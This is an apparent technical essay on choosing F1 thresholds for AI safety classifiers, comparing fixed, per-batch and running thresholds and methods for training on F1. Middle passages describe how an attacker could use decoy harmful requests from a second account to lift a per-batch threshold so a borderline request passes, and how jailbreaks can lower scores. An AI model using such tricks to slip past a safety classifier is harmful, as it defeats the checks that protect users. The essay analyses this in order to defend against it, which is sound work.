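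Micro F1 barely changes with performance on rare categories, so a developer who looked only at micro F1 would hardly notice whether a new classifier for a rare category worked. Suppose a system has 800 true positives, 200 false positives and 200 false negatives across its common categories, for a micro F1 of 0.8. If we add a category with two harmful messages, micro F1 becomes 0.8004 if the classifier catches both without a false alarm, and 0.7992 if it never flags anything in that category.

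Macro F1, by contrast, gives each category the same weight but rises more when flagging improves in rare categories than in common ones. Lipton and colleagues give an example with two categories, whose prevalences are 0.5 and 0.1. Flagging everything gives F1 scores of 0.67 and 0.18, for an average of 0.42. Perfect flags in the common category alone would raise the average to 0.59, while perfect flags in the rare one alone would raise it to 0.83.

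When the classifier for a rare category has no useful information, micro F1 is highest if the classifier flags nothing in that category, because many false alarms there would lower a score computed from counts pooled across all categories. Macro F1 is highest if the classifier flags everything, as with a single useless classifier, because the false alarms don't affect F1 in any other category.

This happened with the 26,853 biomedical terms. Lipton and colleagues set thresholds on the same scores in three ways, to maximise micro F1, macro F1 and the average F1 per article. They saw nothing unusual in the tags when they tuned for micro F1, but when they tuned for macro F1, the system assigned "Platypus" to 980 test articles and "Phosphinic Acids" to 1,401, almost as many as "Female" (1,439). The best F1 was 0.00015 for "Phosphinic Acids" and 0.81 for "Female". A reader who saw only the tag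 counts would think phosphinic acids were a major topic in medicine.

*Detecting experimental techniques and selecting relevant documents for protein-protein interactions* describes a milder case, in a system that tagged biomedical articles with the experimental methods they used. Setting a separate threshold for each method to maximise its F1 gave a better macro F1 than using one threshold for all methods. But the gain for very rare methods was small and came with many false positives, which significantly lowered micro F1, the main measure in the competition the system was built for. Tuning each threshold for accuracy gave a better balance.

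The over-flagging occurred with support vector machines, which learn a boundary between classes. With logistic regression, which outputs probabilities, tuning for F1 worked as well as tuning for accuracy, perhaps because the logistic regression models handled rare methods better. So separate F1 thresholds don't always cause over-flagging.

None of these studies tested a safety classifier, so applying their results to harm categories is inference. If a flag in any one category is enough to refuse a request, a single threshold near zero could make the system refuse nearly every request, however good the other categories are. OpenAI's classifier is much worse at ranking messages for threatening harassment than for sexual content. If its scores were calibrated, tuning for macro F1 would probably set a lower threshold for threatening harassment, so users would get more flags based on weak evidence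 in the category where the classifier is worse.

Tuning for micro F1 could leave a severe but rare harm with almost no flags, as in the weapons example. Neither calculation includes the severity of the harm.

How a policy team divides up its categories would also affect which messages are flagged. Suppose Batches A and B now contain twenty different messages between them, and the developer counts them all as "dangerous content". With a single threshold of 0.329, both messages scored 0.3 pass. The team then splits the category in two, putting Batch A's messages in one and Batch B's in the other, and tunes for macro F1. The 0.3 message from Batch B is now flagged and the one from Batch A still passes, although the messages, their scores and the company's view of what is harmful have not changed.

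### What is wrong with this for the person flagged?

The most obvious objection is that similar cases get different treatment. The message at 0.3 is as likely to be harmful in Batch A as in Batch B, and letting it through would do the same expected damage. If a flag leads to a refusal, whether the user gets an answer depends on other people's messages in the batch.

Other messages can be relevant evidence, as when one account sends fifty slightly different versions of a request, but this evidence belongs in the score. A classifier that uses the account's history could raise the probability of harm from 0.3 to 0.8, and any sensible threshold would then produce a flag. In Batches A and B, the probability is 0.3 both times and only the threshold changes.

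Such a decision is also hard to explain. Lipton and colleagues note that the dependence on the batch makes it hard to relate flags to the probabilities behind them. With a fixed threshold of 0.3, a developer can tell a user that the classifier refuses requests with at least a 30% chance of being harmful. With a threshold recomputed for each batch, the honest explanation for the flag in Batch B is that the request had a 30% chance of being harmful and nobody else sent anything much worse that hour. The user can't check this or learn from it what to avoid next time.

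Appeals would be awkward for a similar reason. Suppose a reviewer checks a flag by running the message through the same procedure again, alone in its batch. If a quiet batch counts as 0, the message will be flagged unless its score is exactly 0, so the reviewer would uphold every flag. If a quiet batch counts as 1, the message will be flagged only if its score is at least 0.5, so the reviewer would overturn every flag on a message that scored lower. To reproduce the original decision, the developer would need to keep the scores of the whole batch, and to justify it, they might have to reveal something about other users' traffic.

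Batch dependence could also help attackers. In Batch B, adding one message at 0.9 let the messages at 0.3 and 0.2 through. Someone with two accounts could send a blatantly harmful request from one so that a borderline request from the other would pass. This wouldn't work for requests that score above 0.5, since the F1 threshold can't exceed 0.5. The batch would also have to be small enough for a few decoys to raise the threshold.

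A fixed threshold can also be arbitrary. A message that scores 0.29 passes and one that scores 0.31 is flagged, though nobody thinks the difference is important. But the same threshold applies to everyone, and the developer can test and defend it in advance.

These objections are weaker when a flag only sends a conversation to a human reviewer. The user may never notice, and the reviewer will make a separate judgement. Sometimes the dependence on the batch is deliberate, as when a team has time to read only the hundred highest-scoring conversations each day.

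### Do large batches solve the problem?

The best objection is that batches of ten are unrealistic, and that the threshold hardly moves in large, stable batches. For 10,000 messages with scores in the same proportions as Batch B, the threshold is 0.1667. Adding one message at 0.9 raises it to 0.1669, so the messages at 0.2 and 0.3 are still flagged. To get the messages at 0.3 through, an attacker would have to add about 910 messages at 0.9, which is probably much harder than finding a better way to phrase the request.

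Chance variation in the threshold also shrinks as batches grow. If the developer draws batches at random from traffic with the same mix of scores as Batch A, the threshold has a standard deviation of about 0.013 for batches of 100 messages and 0.0013 for batches of 10,000. With the larger batches, only messages with scores very close to the threshold could be treated differently from one batch to another, which is not much more arbitrary than a fixed threshold. *Consistency Analysis for Binary Classification Revisited* explores the connection between the two approaches for many metrics.

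However, a batch with many messages can still contain very few harmful ones. If one message in a million falls into some harmful category, a day with a million messages has about one such message. Whether the classifier gives that message a high score can change the best achievable F1 a great deal, and the convention for quiet batches still affects the decision.

Larger batches also don't help if the mix of traffic changes. A batch of 10,000 messages in the proportions of Batch A has a threshold of 0.383, and one in the proportions of Batch B has a threshold of 0.167. A message at 0.3 passes in the first and is flagged in the second, and would be even if each batch had ten million messages. The mix of real traffic could change when a jailbreak spreads on social media, when a new product attracts different users, or when a wave of obvious abuse ends.

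## Should the threshold be fixed in advance or recomputed for each batch?

A developer whose traffic keeps changing can fix one threshold in advance or recompute it for each batch. The better choice depends on which of two definitions of F1 the developer is trying to maximise.

Population utility is the F1 that a rule would get on one endless stream of traffic. We take the expected share of messages in each cell of the table and compute F1 once:

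$$F1_{\text{pop}} = \frac{2 \cdot P(\text{flagged and harmful})}{P(\text{flagged}) + P(\text{harmful})}$$

Expected test utility is the average F1 over endlessly many batches of a given size. For one particular batch of n messages, let sᵢ be 1 if the developer flags message i and 0 otherwise, and let yᵢ be 1 if the message is harmful and 0 otherwise. The expected test utility of the flags is

$$E\left[\frac{2\sum_i s_i y_i}{\sum_i s_i + \sum_i y_i}\right]$$

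The developer knows the messages but not which are harmful, so the average covers every possible combination of harmful messages, each weighted by its probability.

The definitions differ only in whether we average before or after computing F1. For Batch A with three flags, the earlier simple estimate of 0.767 is the population utility for traffic with that mix of scores, and the exact figure of 0.758 is the expected test utility.

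A fixed threshold maximises population utility, and a per-batch threshold maximises expected test utility. When Ye and colleagues compared the two, they called the per-batch method the "decision-theoretic approach" and the fixed-threshold method "empirical utility maximization", because in practice the latter means picking the rule with the highest F1 on labelled data. Dembczyński, Kotłowski and colleagues later introduced the current names in *Consistency Analysis for Binary Classification Revisited*.

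If half of all hours look like Batch A and half look like Batch B, the best fixed threshold is 0.329, the same one we found by pooling the two sets of scores.

| Threshold | Expected F1, hour like A | Expected F1, hour like B | Average over hours | F1 over all traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.329 | 0.758 | 0 | 0.379 | 0.657 |
| Recomputed each hour | 0.758 | 0.278 | 0.518 | 0.622 |

Recomputing the threshold each hour gives a higher average hourly F1 than fixing it in advance, but a lower F1 over the whole year's traffic. The better choice therefore depends on which of these a developer wants to maximize, and I doubt many developers have a strong view about that.

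### Finding the best flags for one batch

Lewis showed in 1995 that the best set of items to flag is always the k highest-scoring ones, for some k. This result is now called the probability ranking principle.

To see why, suppose a developer has flagged one message and passed another that is more likely to be harmful. Swapping the two decisions changes neither the number of flags nor the number of harmful messages. If both messages are harmful, or neither is, F1 stays the same. If exactly one is harmful, it is more likely to be the newly flagged one, so the swap raises expected F1. We can repeat this until no passed message scores higher than a flagged one.

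Natarajan and colleagues extended the principle to every metric, such as the Jaccard index, that rises when the classifier catches more harmful messages while the number of flags and the number of harmful messages stay constant. A review team that can read exactly 100 conversations a day should therefore read the 100 with the highest scores, whichever of these metrics it prefers, and doesn't need to calculate a threshold.

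The swap argument assumes that whether one message is harmful is independent of the others, so it can fail when messages are connected. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a coordinated campaign is under way. If it is, message X is harmful, and so are ten others hidden among a thousand that look innocent. Message Y has a 45% chance of being harmful, but only when there is no campaign. Flagging X alone gives an expected F1 of 0.083, because whenever X is harmful, the classifier misses the ten others. Flagging Y alone gives 0.45, and flagging both gives 0.377. Flagging only Y is therefore best, even though X is more likely to be harmful.

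*On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure maximizers* (2013) gives an exact method that doesn't assume independence. For each k, it ranks messages by how much each would add to expected F1 as one of k flags, and takes the top k. This requires a separate number for every combination of message and k, and Ye and colleagues point out that calculating these can take a lot of computation. They also cite tests on real datasets in which methods that assumed independence did at least as well as methods that didn't.

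With independence, only k remains to be found. If k₁ of the k flagged messages are harmful and k₂ of the others are, F1 is 2k₁ / (k + k₁ + k₂). We could average this over all values of k₁ and k₂ separately for each k, but that takes on the order of n³ steps. Ye and colleagues reduced this to n² by reusing work from one k to the next. Their algorithm starts with every message flagged and removes the lowest-scoring flag at each step. As it goes, it keeps a table of s(k, α), the average of 1 / (α + k₂), for every value of α that k + k₁ might take. When message k, with score p_k, loses its flag, the table changes as follows:

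$$s(k-1, \alpha) = p_k \cdot s(k, \alpha + 1) + (1 - p_k) \cdot s(k, \alpha)$$

The message is harmful with probability p_k, in which case it adds one to the count of unflagged harmful messages; otherwise it adds nothing. Each entry therefore needs only one small calculation per step. The expected F1 of flagging the top k is the sum of 2k₁ · s(k, k + k₁) over all values of k₁, with each term weighted by the probability of that k₁.

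Ye and colleagues report that this algorithm processes tens of thousands of messages in seconds, while earlier algorithms took hours or more. But processing a million messages from a single day would still take around a trillion steps.

For batches that large, the simple estimate we used for Batch A is enough. It replaces the number of true positives and the number of harmful messages with their expected values, so one pass down the sorted scores finds the best k. Lewis had suggested a similar estimate without proving how accurate it was. Dembczyński and colleagues proved limits on the simple estimate's error and added a more accurate version that corrects for how much the two numbers vary. For three flags in Batch A, the simple estimate is 0.767, the corrected estimate is 0.762, and the exact value is 0.758. On seven real datasets, choosing k by the simple estimate changed the final F1 by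 at most 0.0009, and the corrected version matched the exact algorithm to four decimal places. So computation is not a good reason to avoid per-batch thresholds.

### When the two approaches agree

Dembczyński and colleagues proved that the two approaches become equivalent as batches grow. In a large enough batch, the per-batch threshold almost certainly comes as close as we like to the best population utility, and the fixed threshold comes equally close to the best expected test utility. The theorem has four conditions:

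- The messages in a batch are independent random draws from the same traffic.
- The metric satisfies the condition that Natarajan and colleagues used to extend the ranking principle.
- Small changes in the shares of messages that are flagged, harmful or both cause only small changes in the metric. How small may depend on the prevalence.
- The scores are spread along the scale, so no sizeable group of messages has exactly the same score.

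The last condition matters because a fixed threshold flags either all or none of the messages that share a score, while flagging the top k can include only some of them.

For any threshold on the true probability of harm, population utility and expected test utility on a batch of n items differ by at most order 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving this bound requires a batch four times as large. Dembczyński and colleagues also show that no better rate holds for all the metrics their theorem covers.

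Hours like A and B don't meet the first condition, so the two rows of the earlier table would still differ no matter how many messages each hour had. The equivalence holds for stable traffic, but developers are most tempted to recompute the threshold when traffic is unstable.

The guarantee is also weaker when harm is rare, because a small change in the counts can change F1 by up to 2/p times as much, where p is the prevalence. At a prevalence of 1%, a worst-case bound by Ye and colleagues requires about 98 million messages to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that a classifier's F1 on a batch is within 0.1 of its population value. For a classifier with precision and recall of 0.7, a standard approximation gives a much less pessimistic figure of about 5,000 messages, about 50 of them harmful.

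Precision alone does not meet the third condition, because when a rule flags almost nothing, a tiny increase in the flag rate can halve precision. Suppose one message in a million is certainly harmful and all the others have at most a 90% chance of being harmful. The most precise rule over all traffic flags only the certain cases, with a precision of 1. But 99.9% of batches of 1,000 messages contain no such case, so this rule flags nothing in them and scores zero if we count 0/0 as zero. A per-batch rule would flag the message most likely to be harmful and could have an expected precision of 0.9. The difference remains large until batches contain about a million messages. Dembczyński and colleagues use a similar example, with a tiny group of certain cases, to prove that the two approaches can differ.

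F1 is more stable because its denominator also includes the harmful messages, so the denominator can't get close to zero just because the classifier flags few messages.

### How much depends on the scores

Ye and colleagues tested both approaches on artificial data with known true probabilities. In one experiment, 5% of examples belonged to the class of interest, and the team ran 2,000 trials with batches of 100. They used the true model and two versions of logistic regression trained on 1,000 examples. One version had no constant term, so it couldn't learn that the class was rare.

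| Source of the scores | Mean F1, per-batch threshold | Mean F1, fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True model | 63.3% | 60.7% |
| Logistic regression | 63.0% | 62.0% |
| Logistic regression without the constant | 36.7% | 60.8% |

With good scores, recomputing the threshold gained one to three percentage points, but with bad scores it lost 24. The fixed threshold did much better with the bad scores because Ye and colleagues had chosen it on labelled data. The model without the constant still ranked examples well, which is enough to find a good threshold when labels are available, but the per-batch method used the model's scores as true probabilities.

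In a version with 3,000 test examples and supposedly the same settings, the true model scored 92.7% with per-batch thresholds and 92.3% with a fixed one. The equivalence theorem predicts these closer results. But batches of 100 should lower F1 only to about 90%, not about 60%, so the two experiments probably differed in something besides batch size. Comparisons within each experiment are more reliable than comparisons between them.

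A fixed threshold can't make up for a model that ranks badly. In another test, Ye and colleagues moved the data far from the origin, which made logistic regression without a constant term fit very poorly. The fixed and per-batch thresholds both reached an F1 of about 66%, compared with a best possible 97.7%. With the constant term included, the fixed threshold reached 89.3% and the per-batch threshold 67.8%.

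On real text, the gain from per-batch thresholds came from rare categories. Ye and colleagues sorted Reuters news stories into topics and averaged F1 over the topics. Across all 90 topics with at least one example in both the training and test sets, logistic regression scored 39.9% with per-batch thresholds and 36.6% with fixed ones. For the ten topics with at least 50 examples in each set, it scored 75.6% with per-batch thresholds and 75.7% with fixed ones. This is encouraging for rare categories of harm, but the rare topics also had the fewest examples for estimating the probabilities.

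Recomputing the threshold for each batch helped most when traffic changed. Ye and colleagues trained a model on data in which half the examples belonged to the target class, then tested it only on examples whose true probability was below 0.5. This resembles a day when all the obvious abuse disappears and only doubtful messages remain. The per-batch threshold scored 38% against 21% for the fixed one with the true model, and 36% against 11% with the learned model.

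The half-of-F1 rule helps explain this. The best F1 on the original data was about 0.98, so the fixed threshold was probably just under 0.5, and few of the remaining examples reached it. The best F1 on the harder examples was only 0.38, which implies a threshold of about 0.19.

In this test, the mix of examples changed but the probability for any given example did not. A new jailbreak, however, might disguise requests that would have scored 0.8 so that they score 0.2. Recomputing the threshold can't correct for this, because the calculation assumes that 20% of messages with a score of 0.2 are harmful, so it would underestimate both the prevalence of harm and the value of flagging those requests.

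Dembczyński and colleagues explain why more traffic doesn't correct the errors caused by inaccurate scores. When a developer chooses a fixed threshold on labelled data, the loss from choosing it imperfectly shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labelled messages. The per-batch method has two further sources of error that don't shrink as the batch grows. It misestimates the prevalence if the average score differs from the true prevalence, and the number of true positives if the scores of flagged messages are too high or too low.

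Recalibration can reduce both errors. Dembczyński and colleagues converted raw scores into probabilities by fitting a curve that never falls as the score rises. On Spambase, a collection of emails, this raised the per-batch method's F1 from 0.845 to 0.891, compared with 0.884 for a fixed threshold on the original scores. Recalibration improved the per-batch result on six of their seven datasets, but the recalibrated method beat the fixed threshold on only three. Fitting the curve takes labelled data, so a developer who recomputes thresholds still needs labels, although not for every new batch.

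### Blocking and review

A classifier that refuses requests must act on each one before the batch is complete, so per-batch thresholds suit only decisions that can wait, such as which of yesterday's conversations a person should read.

For offline review, I would consider a per-batch threshold if the developer had recently checked the calibration and the size of the review team could vary with the traffic. If the team can read only a fixed number of conversations, its capacity already determines k. If the calibration is doubtful, a fixed threshold tested on labelled traffic is safer. In Ye and colleagues' experiments on stable data, the losses from bad scores were much larger than the gains from recomputing.

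A developer could also calculate a threshold from yesterday's scores and use it for today's refusals. This avoids the wait and needs no new labels. But it still depends on calibration, and the threshold will be a day out of date whenever the traffic changes.

### Updating the threshold after every message

Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2015), in *Online F-Measure Optimization*, proposed a threshold that changes continuously. Each message gets an immediate decision, based only on earlier messages, and the threshold is always half of the F1 so far:

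$$\text{threshold} = \frac{\text{true positives so far}}{\text{harmful messages so far} + \text{flags so far}}$$

The batch of 1,000 messages from the start has 16 true positives, 20 harmful messages and 40 flags, so the threshold is 16/60, or 0.267. If the next message scores 0.3, it gets a flag. The threshold then rises to 17/62, or 0.274, if the message turns out to be harmful, and falls to 16/61, or 0.262, if it turns out to be harmless. If the message had scored 0.2 and passed, the threshold would fall to 0.262 if it was harmful and stay at 0.267 if it was harmless.

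On average, each adjustment moves the threshold towards its best value, and the adjustments get smaller as the counts grow. Busa-Fekete and colleagues proved that the threshold and the running F1 both converge to their best values if messages are independent draws from unchanging traffic and the errors in the scores shrink fast enough over time.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues compared the running threshold with the usual approach of training a model and then tuning its threshold on separate labelled data. Across ten datasets and three types of model, the F1 scores differed significantly in only 7 of 30 comparisons, and the running threshold didn't need separate tuning data. In some cases the running F1 failed to reach the expected level. They thought this might be because two of the three types of model tend to give poor probabilities. The class of interest made up at least about 24% of each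 dataset, a much larger share than harm usually has in live traffic, so the results provide little evidence of how the method would work at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2018) later improved on this algorithm in *Faster Online Learning of Optimal Threshold for Consistent F-measure Optimization*. They adjust the threshold differently and prove that it approaches the best value at a rate of about 1/√n. Busa-Fekete and colleagues had proved that their algorithm converges, but not how fast.

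*A General Online Algorithm for Optimizing Complex Performance Metrics* (Kotłowski, Wydmuch and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to many other metrics. For each message, the algorithm calculates how much one more true positive, false positive or false negative would change the metric at the current counts. It flags the message if flagging has a better expected effect than passing. For F1, this gives exactly the half-of-F1 rule. The paper's guaranteed rates of convergence don't cover F1 for a single category, but the algorithm performed well on F1 in the experiments.

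All these methods need the true label of every message, including those that pass. Moderation teams usually learn the labels only of messages they review, which are mostly flagged ones. In the example, a team that reviewed only the 40 flags would know about 16 of the 20 harmful messages and would set the threshold at 16/56, or 0.286, instead of 0.267. Leaving out the missed harm makes the classifier look better than it is, which raises the threshold and lets more harm through uncounted.

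The team could also label a random tenth of the 960 messages that passed and count each harmful one as ten. But only four of the 960 are harmful, so about two-thirds of these samples would contain none, and the threshold would stay at 0.286. If a sample contained one, the threshold would drop to 16/66, or 0.242. When harmful messages are rare, a team would need to label a great many harmless ones to get a steady estimate.

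Kotłowski and colleagues also tested a version that uses no labels while it runs. When it flags a message with a score of 0.3, it adds 0.3 to its count of true positives and 0.7 to its count of false positives. On a dataset of Amazon products with 13,330 categories, this version had an average F1 of 47.7% across categories, against 43.0% for the version with labels and 28.8% for a threshold of 0.5. They think it did better because many categories had few examples, which made counts based on labels noisier than counts based on scores. They proved that this version converges only for scores that equal the true probabilities, so it depends on calibration, as a per-batch threshold does.

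A running threshold is also slow to adapt when it has a long history. Suppose the classifier has seen 10,000 messages in the proportions of Batch A, so the threshold has settled at 2,300/6,000, or 0.383. The traffic then changes to the proportions of Batch B, where the highest score is 0.3. The classifier flags nothing, and the threshold falls only as reviewers add missed harmful messages to the count. The threshold reaches 0.3, and the classifier starts flagging again, after about 16,700 more messages, of which 1,670 are harmful. A developer could speed this up by counting only the past week's messages, but the counts would be smaller and noisier, and the proofs of convergence wouldn't apply.

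Kotłowski and colleagues show that no algorithm of this kind can do well on every possible sequence of messages, even with perfect scores. Their proof uses a different metric, but the same problem arises with F1. Suppose every morning message scores 0.3, and the classifier must flag or pass each one before the same number of messages arrives in the afternoon. If the afternoon messages all score 0, flagging the whole morning gives the best F1 for the day, about 0.46, while passing the whole morning gives at most zero. If the afternoon messages all score 0.9, flagging only the afternoon gives 0.82, while flagging both the morning and the afternoon gives 0.75.

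## How is F1 optimised when it cannot be computed message by message?

The methods so far find the best threshold for a classifier whose scores are already fixed. A developer could also use F1 earlier, while training the classifier. Training normally lowers a loss, which is a penalty for how wrong the model is on each message, added up over all the training data. F1 doesn't provide a penalty for a single message, and the simplest workaround is to ignore F1 until training is over.

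### Train first, then set the threshold

*Consistent Classification Algorithms for Multi-class Non-Decomposable Performance Metrics* (Ramaswamy, Narasimhan and Agarwal, 2018) sets out this two-step method. The developer trains a classifier with an ordinary loss on part of the labelled data, then tunes the threshold for F1 on the rest.

Classifiers are commonly trained on log loss instead, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the correct answer. If 30% of messages of a certain kind are harmful, giving each of them a score of 0.3 minimises their average log loss. Training on log loss therefore pushes scores towards the true probabilities of harm, and some threshold on those probabilities gives the best possible F1.

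Koyejo et al. (2014) and Narasimhan et al. (2014) proved that methods of this kind are consistent, meaning that F1 approaches the best possible value as the labelled data grows. The labelled messages must be drawn independently from the traffic the classifier will face, and training must recover the true probabilities in the long run. Koyejo et al. also assumed that the probabilities are spread smoothly around the best threshold. Kotłowski and Dembczyński (2018) showed in *Surrogate regret bounds for generalized classification performance metrics* that this assumption is unnecessary.

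Consistency says little about how well the method works with a limited amount of data. Kotłowski and Dembczyński prove a bound that holds for any classifier, however imperfect. For F1 and log loss, it comes to

$$F^* - F1 \le \frac{\sqrt{2}}{p}\sqrt{\text{excess log loss}}$$

Here F* is the best possible F1, F1 is what the classifier achieves at its own best threshold, and p is the prevalence. The excess log loss is the classifier's average log loss minus that of the true probabilities.

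The guarantee is very weak for rare harm because prevalence is in the denominator. An F1 within 0.1 of the best is guaranteed only if the excess log loss is at most 0.00125 at a prevalence of 50%, or 0.000002 at a prevalence of 2%. For comparison, giving every message a score of 0.02 at the lower prevalence would result in an average log loss of about 0.098. The bound is so strict because it covers the worst case, where the errors in the scores are concentrated on messages near the threshold and move them to the wrong side. Real classifiers can get much closer to the best F1 than the bound guarantees.

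The guarantee doesn't cover some popular losses, such as the hinge loss that support vector machines use. The hinge loss is zero once a message is on the correct side of the boundary by a sufficient margin, which is enough to separate the classes but not to recover probabilities.

The two-step method also gets harder with more than two classes, as when a classifier must assign each message to exactly one category, because the developer has to search over a set of weights instead of one threshold. Ramaswamy and colleagues designed a faster method, but its guarantee covers only concave metrics, and F1 isn't concave. Moderation systems that score each category separately avoid the problem because each category has its own yes-or-no decision.

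### Turning F1 into error costs

Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet (2015), in *Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures*, found a way to use F1 during training without computing it for single messages. Instead of asking for the highest F1, we can ask whether F1 is at least some target t. Let P be the number of harmful messages in the batch, so that TP = P − FN. Then

$$\frac{2(P - FN)}{2P - FN + FP} \ge t \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad (2-t)\,FN + t\,FP \le (2-2t)\,P$$

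The left side of the second inequality is a sum over messages, in which each missed harmful message adds 2 − t and each false alarm adds t. The right side is a limit on that sum, and it depends only on the target and the number of harmful messages.

The earlier batch of 1,000 messages had 20 harmful messages, 4 misses and 24 false alarms, which gives an F1 of 0.53. For a target of 0.5, the weighted errors total 4 × 1.5 + 24 × 0.5 = 18 and the limit is 20, so F1 is at least 0.5. For a target of 0.6, they total 4 × 1.4 + 24 × 0.6 = 20 and the limit is 16, so F1 is below 0.6.

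For a given target t, the best decision on each message no longer depends on the others. If a message has a calibrated score s, passing it has an expected loss of s(2 − t) and flagging it has an expected loss of (1 − s)t. The loss from flagging is no greater than the loss from passing when s ≥ t/2. If t is the best achievable F1, this is the half-of-F1 rule.

We don't know the best F1 in advance, but we can start with any set of flags, use its F1 as the target, find the cheapest flags for that target, and repeat. For Batch A, we can start by flagging every message with a score above 0 and use the simple estimate of F1:

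| Target t | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | Threshold | Messages flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | above 0 | 7 | 0.600 |
| 0.600 | 1.400 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 4 | 0.743 |
| 0.743 | 1.257 | 0.743 | 0.371 | 3 | 0.767 |
| 0.767 | 1.233 | 0.767 | 0.383 | 3 | 0.767 |

The last round flags the same three messages as the one before, so the process stops. If it starts by flagging only the message at 0.9, the first F1 is 0.450, which gives a threshold of 0.225 and four flags. The process still ends with the same three messages flagged.

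F1 can't fall from one round to the next. The old flags have an F1 of exactly t, so their cost equals the budget. The new flags have the lowest possible cost, so they stay within the budget, and their F1 is therefore at least t. When F1 stops rising, the lowest possible cost equals the budget, so no set of flags has a higher F1.

With fixed scores, this only finds a threshold that we could also find by trying them all. Puthiya Parambath and colleagues instead train a new classifier for each target, with the two kinds of error weighted accordingly, and keep the one with the highest F1 on held-out data. This can help when the model is too simple to represent the true probabilities. For example, a linear classifier separates harmful from harmless messages with a straight boundary. Changing the threshold only shifts that boundary, but retraining with different error weights can also change its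 angle.

They show the difference on an artificial dataset with four clusters, where about 2% of the points belong to the class of interest. The best F1 a straight boundary could achieve was 67.5%. Logistic regression got no higher than 56.5%, even with 100,000 examples, because a linear model couldn't fit the probabilities in these clusters. A support vector machine with both cost weights and a tuned threshold reached 67.5%. Consistency proofs for the two-step method don't help in a case like this, since more data will never make the linear model's probabilities correct.

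Puthiya Parambath and colleagues prove that their reduction works for any dataset and any type of classifier, provided that training exactly minimises the weighted number of errors. In practice, training algorithms replace the error count with a smoother loss, which is why the paper's classifiers still benefited from tuning the threshold afterwards.

Training once per target can also take a lot of computation. The guarantee requires more closely spaced targets when the class is rare. At a prevalence of 2%, guaranteeing an F1 within 0.1 of the best takes roughly a thousand targets, while the experiments used 19. Kotłowski and Dembczyński argue that the extra training runs are unnecessary with log loss. If the probabilities are accurate, one classifier is close to optimal for every pair of error costs, and only the threshold has to change. Retraining is therefore most justified when the developer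 has reason to think the probabilities are inaccurate.

### Training on F1 itself

A more ambitious approach is to make F1 the training objective. Most models learn by following a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters improves the objective fastest. But a very small change usually doesn't move any message across the threshold, so F1 stays the same and the gradient is zero. Developers therefore need a surrogate, a substitute objective that responds to small changes.

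Thorsten Joachims proposed an influential one in 2005, in a method for support vector machines. It compares the correct flags with every other possible set of flags for the whole batch. Kar, Narasimhan and Jain (2018), in *Online and Stochastic Gradient Methods for Non-decomposable Loss Functions*, give the general formula, which for F1 is

$$\text{loss} = \max_{\bar y}\left[\sum_i (\bar y_i - y_i)\,f_i - F1(\bar y, y)\right]$$

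Here fᵢ is the model's raw score for message i, which can be any number. The true label yᵢ is 1 for a harmful message and −1 for a harmless one, and ȳ is a candidate set of flags coded the same way. The sum measures how much better the candidate fits the raw scores than the correct flags do. The loss reaches its minimum when the correct flags fit the scores better than every candidate by at least 1 minus the candidate's F1. The required margin is 0.1 for a candidate with an F1 of 0.9 and 0.8 for one with an F1 of 0.2.

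A batch of 1,000 messages has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidate sets, but F1 depends only on the number of harmful messages caught and the number of false alarms. If 20 messages are harmful, the first number can be 0 to 20 and the second 0 to 980, which gives 21 × 981 = 20,601 combinations. For each combination, the candidate set that best fits the scores leaves out the lowest-scoring harmful messages and includes the highest-scoring harmless ones. An algorithm can therefore find the maximum by sorting the scores and checking each combination.

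For a linear model this loss is convex, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum. However, Puthiya Parambath and colleagues point out that the method isn't guaranteed to reach the best F1, because the loss is only a surrogate for F1.

Another option is to put the scores themselves into the formula for F1 in place of the flags. If sᵢ is the score and yᵢ is now 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, this "soft F1" is

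$$F_{\text{soft}} = \frac{2\sum_i s_i y_i}{\sum_i s_i + \sum_i y_i}$$

A message scored 0.7 counts as seven-tenths of a flag, so small changes to the scores now change the approximated F1. Martin Jansche proposed a similar approximation for logistic models in 2005. It isn't convex, so training can stop at a local maximum. Puthiya Parambath and colleagues report that Jansche dealt with this by running the training several times and keeping the best result.

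The effect of one score on soft F1 has a simple form. If D is the denominator, then

$$\frac{\partial F_{\text{soft}}}{\partial s_i} = \frac{2y_i - F_{\text{soft}}}{D}$$

Training on soft F1 pushes the score of a harmful message up in proportion to 2 − F and the score of a harmless one down in proportion to F, where F is the current soft F1. These are the two error weights from the previous method, with the current soft F1 as the target. Training on soft F1 is therefore in effect training on weighted errors, with the weights updated as training proceeds.

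This hurts calibration. In Batch A, a message with a 60% chance of being harmful gets an average push proportional to 2 × 0.6 − 0.767, which is positive. The push stays positive however high the score is, so with enough training a flexible model would score the message close to 1. It would score a message with a 30% chance close to 0. The scores become almost yes-or-no flags, which makes it hard for a developer to choose a different threshold later, perhaps because the prevalence has changed. Log loss doesn't have this problem, because its average is lowest when the score equals the true probability.

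### Mini-batches give a biased gradient

Large models learn from mini-batches because computing a gradient on all the training data at every step would take too long. With an ordinary loss, a mini-batch gradient is noisy, but the average over all possible mini-batches equals the gradient on the full data.

Averaging the gradients of mini-batch F1 gives the gradient of average mini-batch F1, which is generally not the same as F1 calculated on all the data together. Training on random mini-batches of 64 therefore optimises for expected F1 on batches of 64, while the developer presumably wants the highest F1 over all traffic. Li and Wu (2026), in *A Stochastic Gradient Algorithm for Non-Separable Optimization with Convergence Guarantee*, distinguish this bias, which pushes training towards a different objective, from ordinary sampling noise, which tends to cancel out over many steps.

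The bias gets much worse when harm is rare. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, 99.4% of random mini-batches of 64 contain no harmful message. The numerator of soft F1 is then zero whatever the scores are. Soft F1 and its gradient are therefore also zero, so the classifier learns nothing from false alarms in these mini-batches.

The remaining 0.6% are the only mini-batches that affect training, and nearly all of them contain exactly one harmful message. Harmful messages are therefore about 156 times as common in these mini-batches as in all traffic. Consider a classifier that catches 80% of harmful messages and flags 1% of harmless ones. Over all traffic, it raises about 125 false alarms for every harmful message it catches, so its F1 is 0.016. Its average F1 on mini-batches with one harmful message is 0.66.

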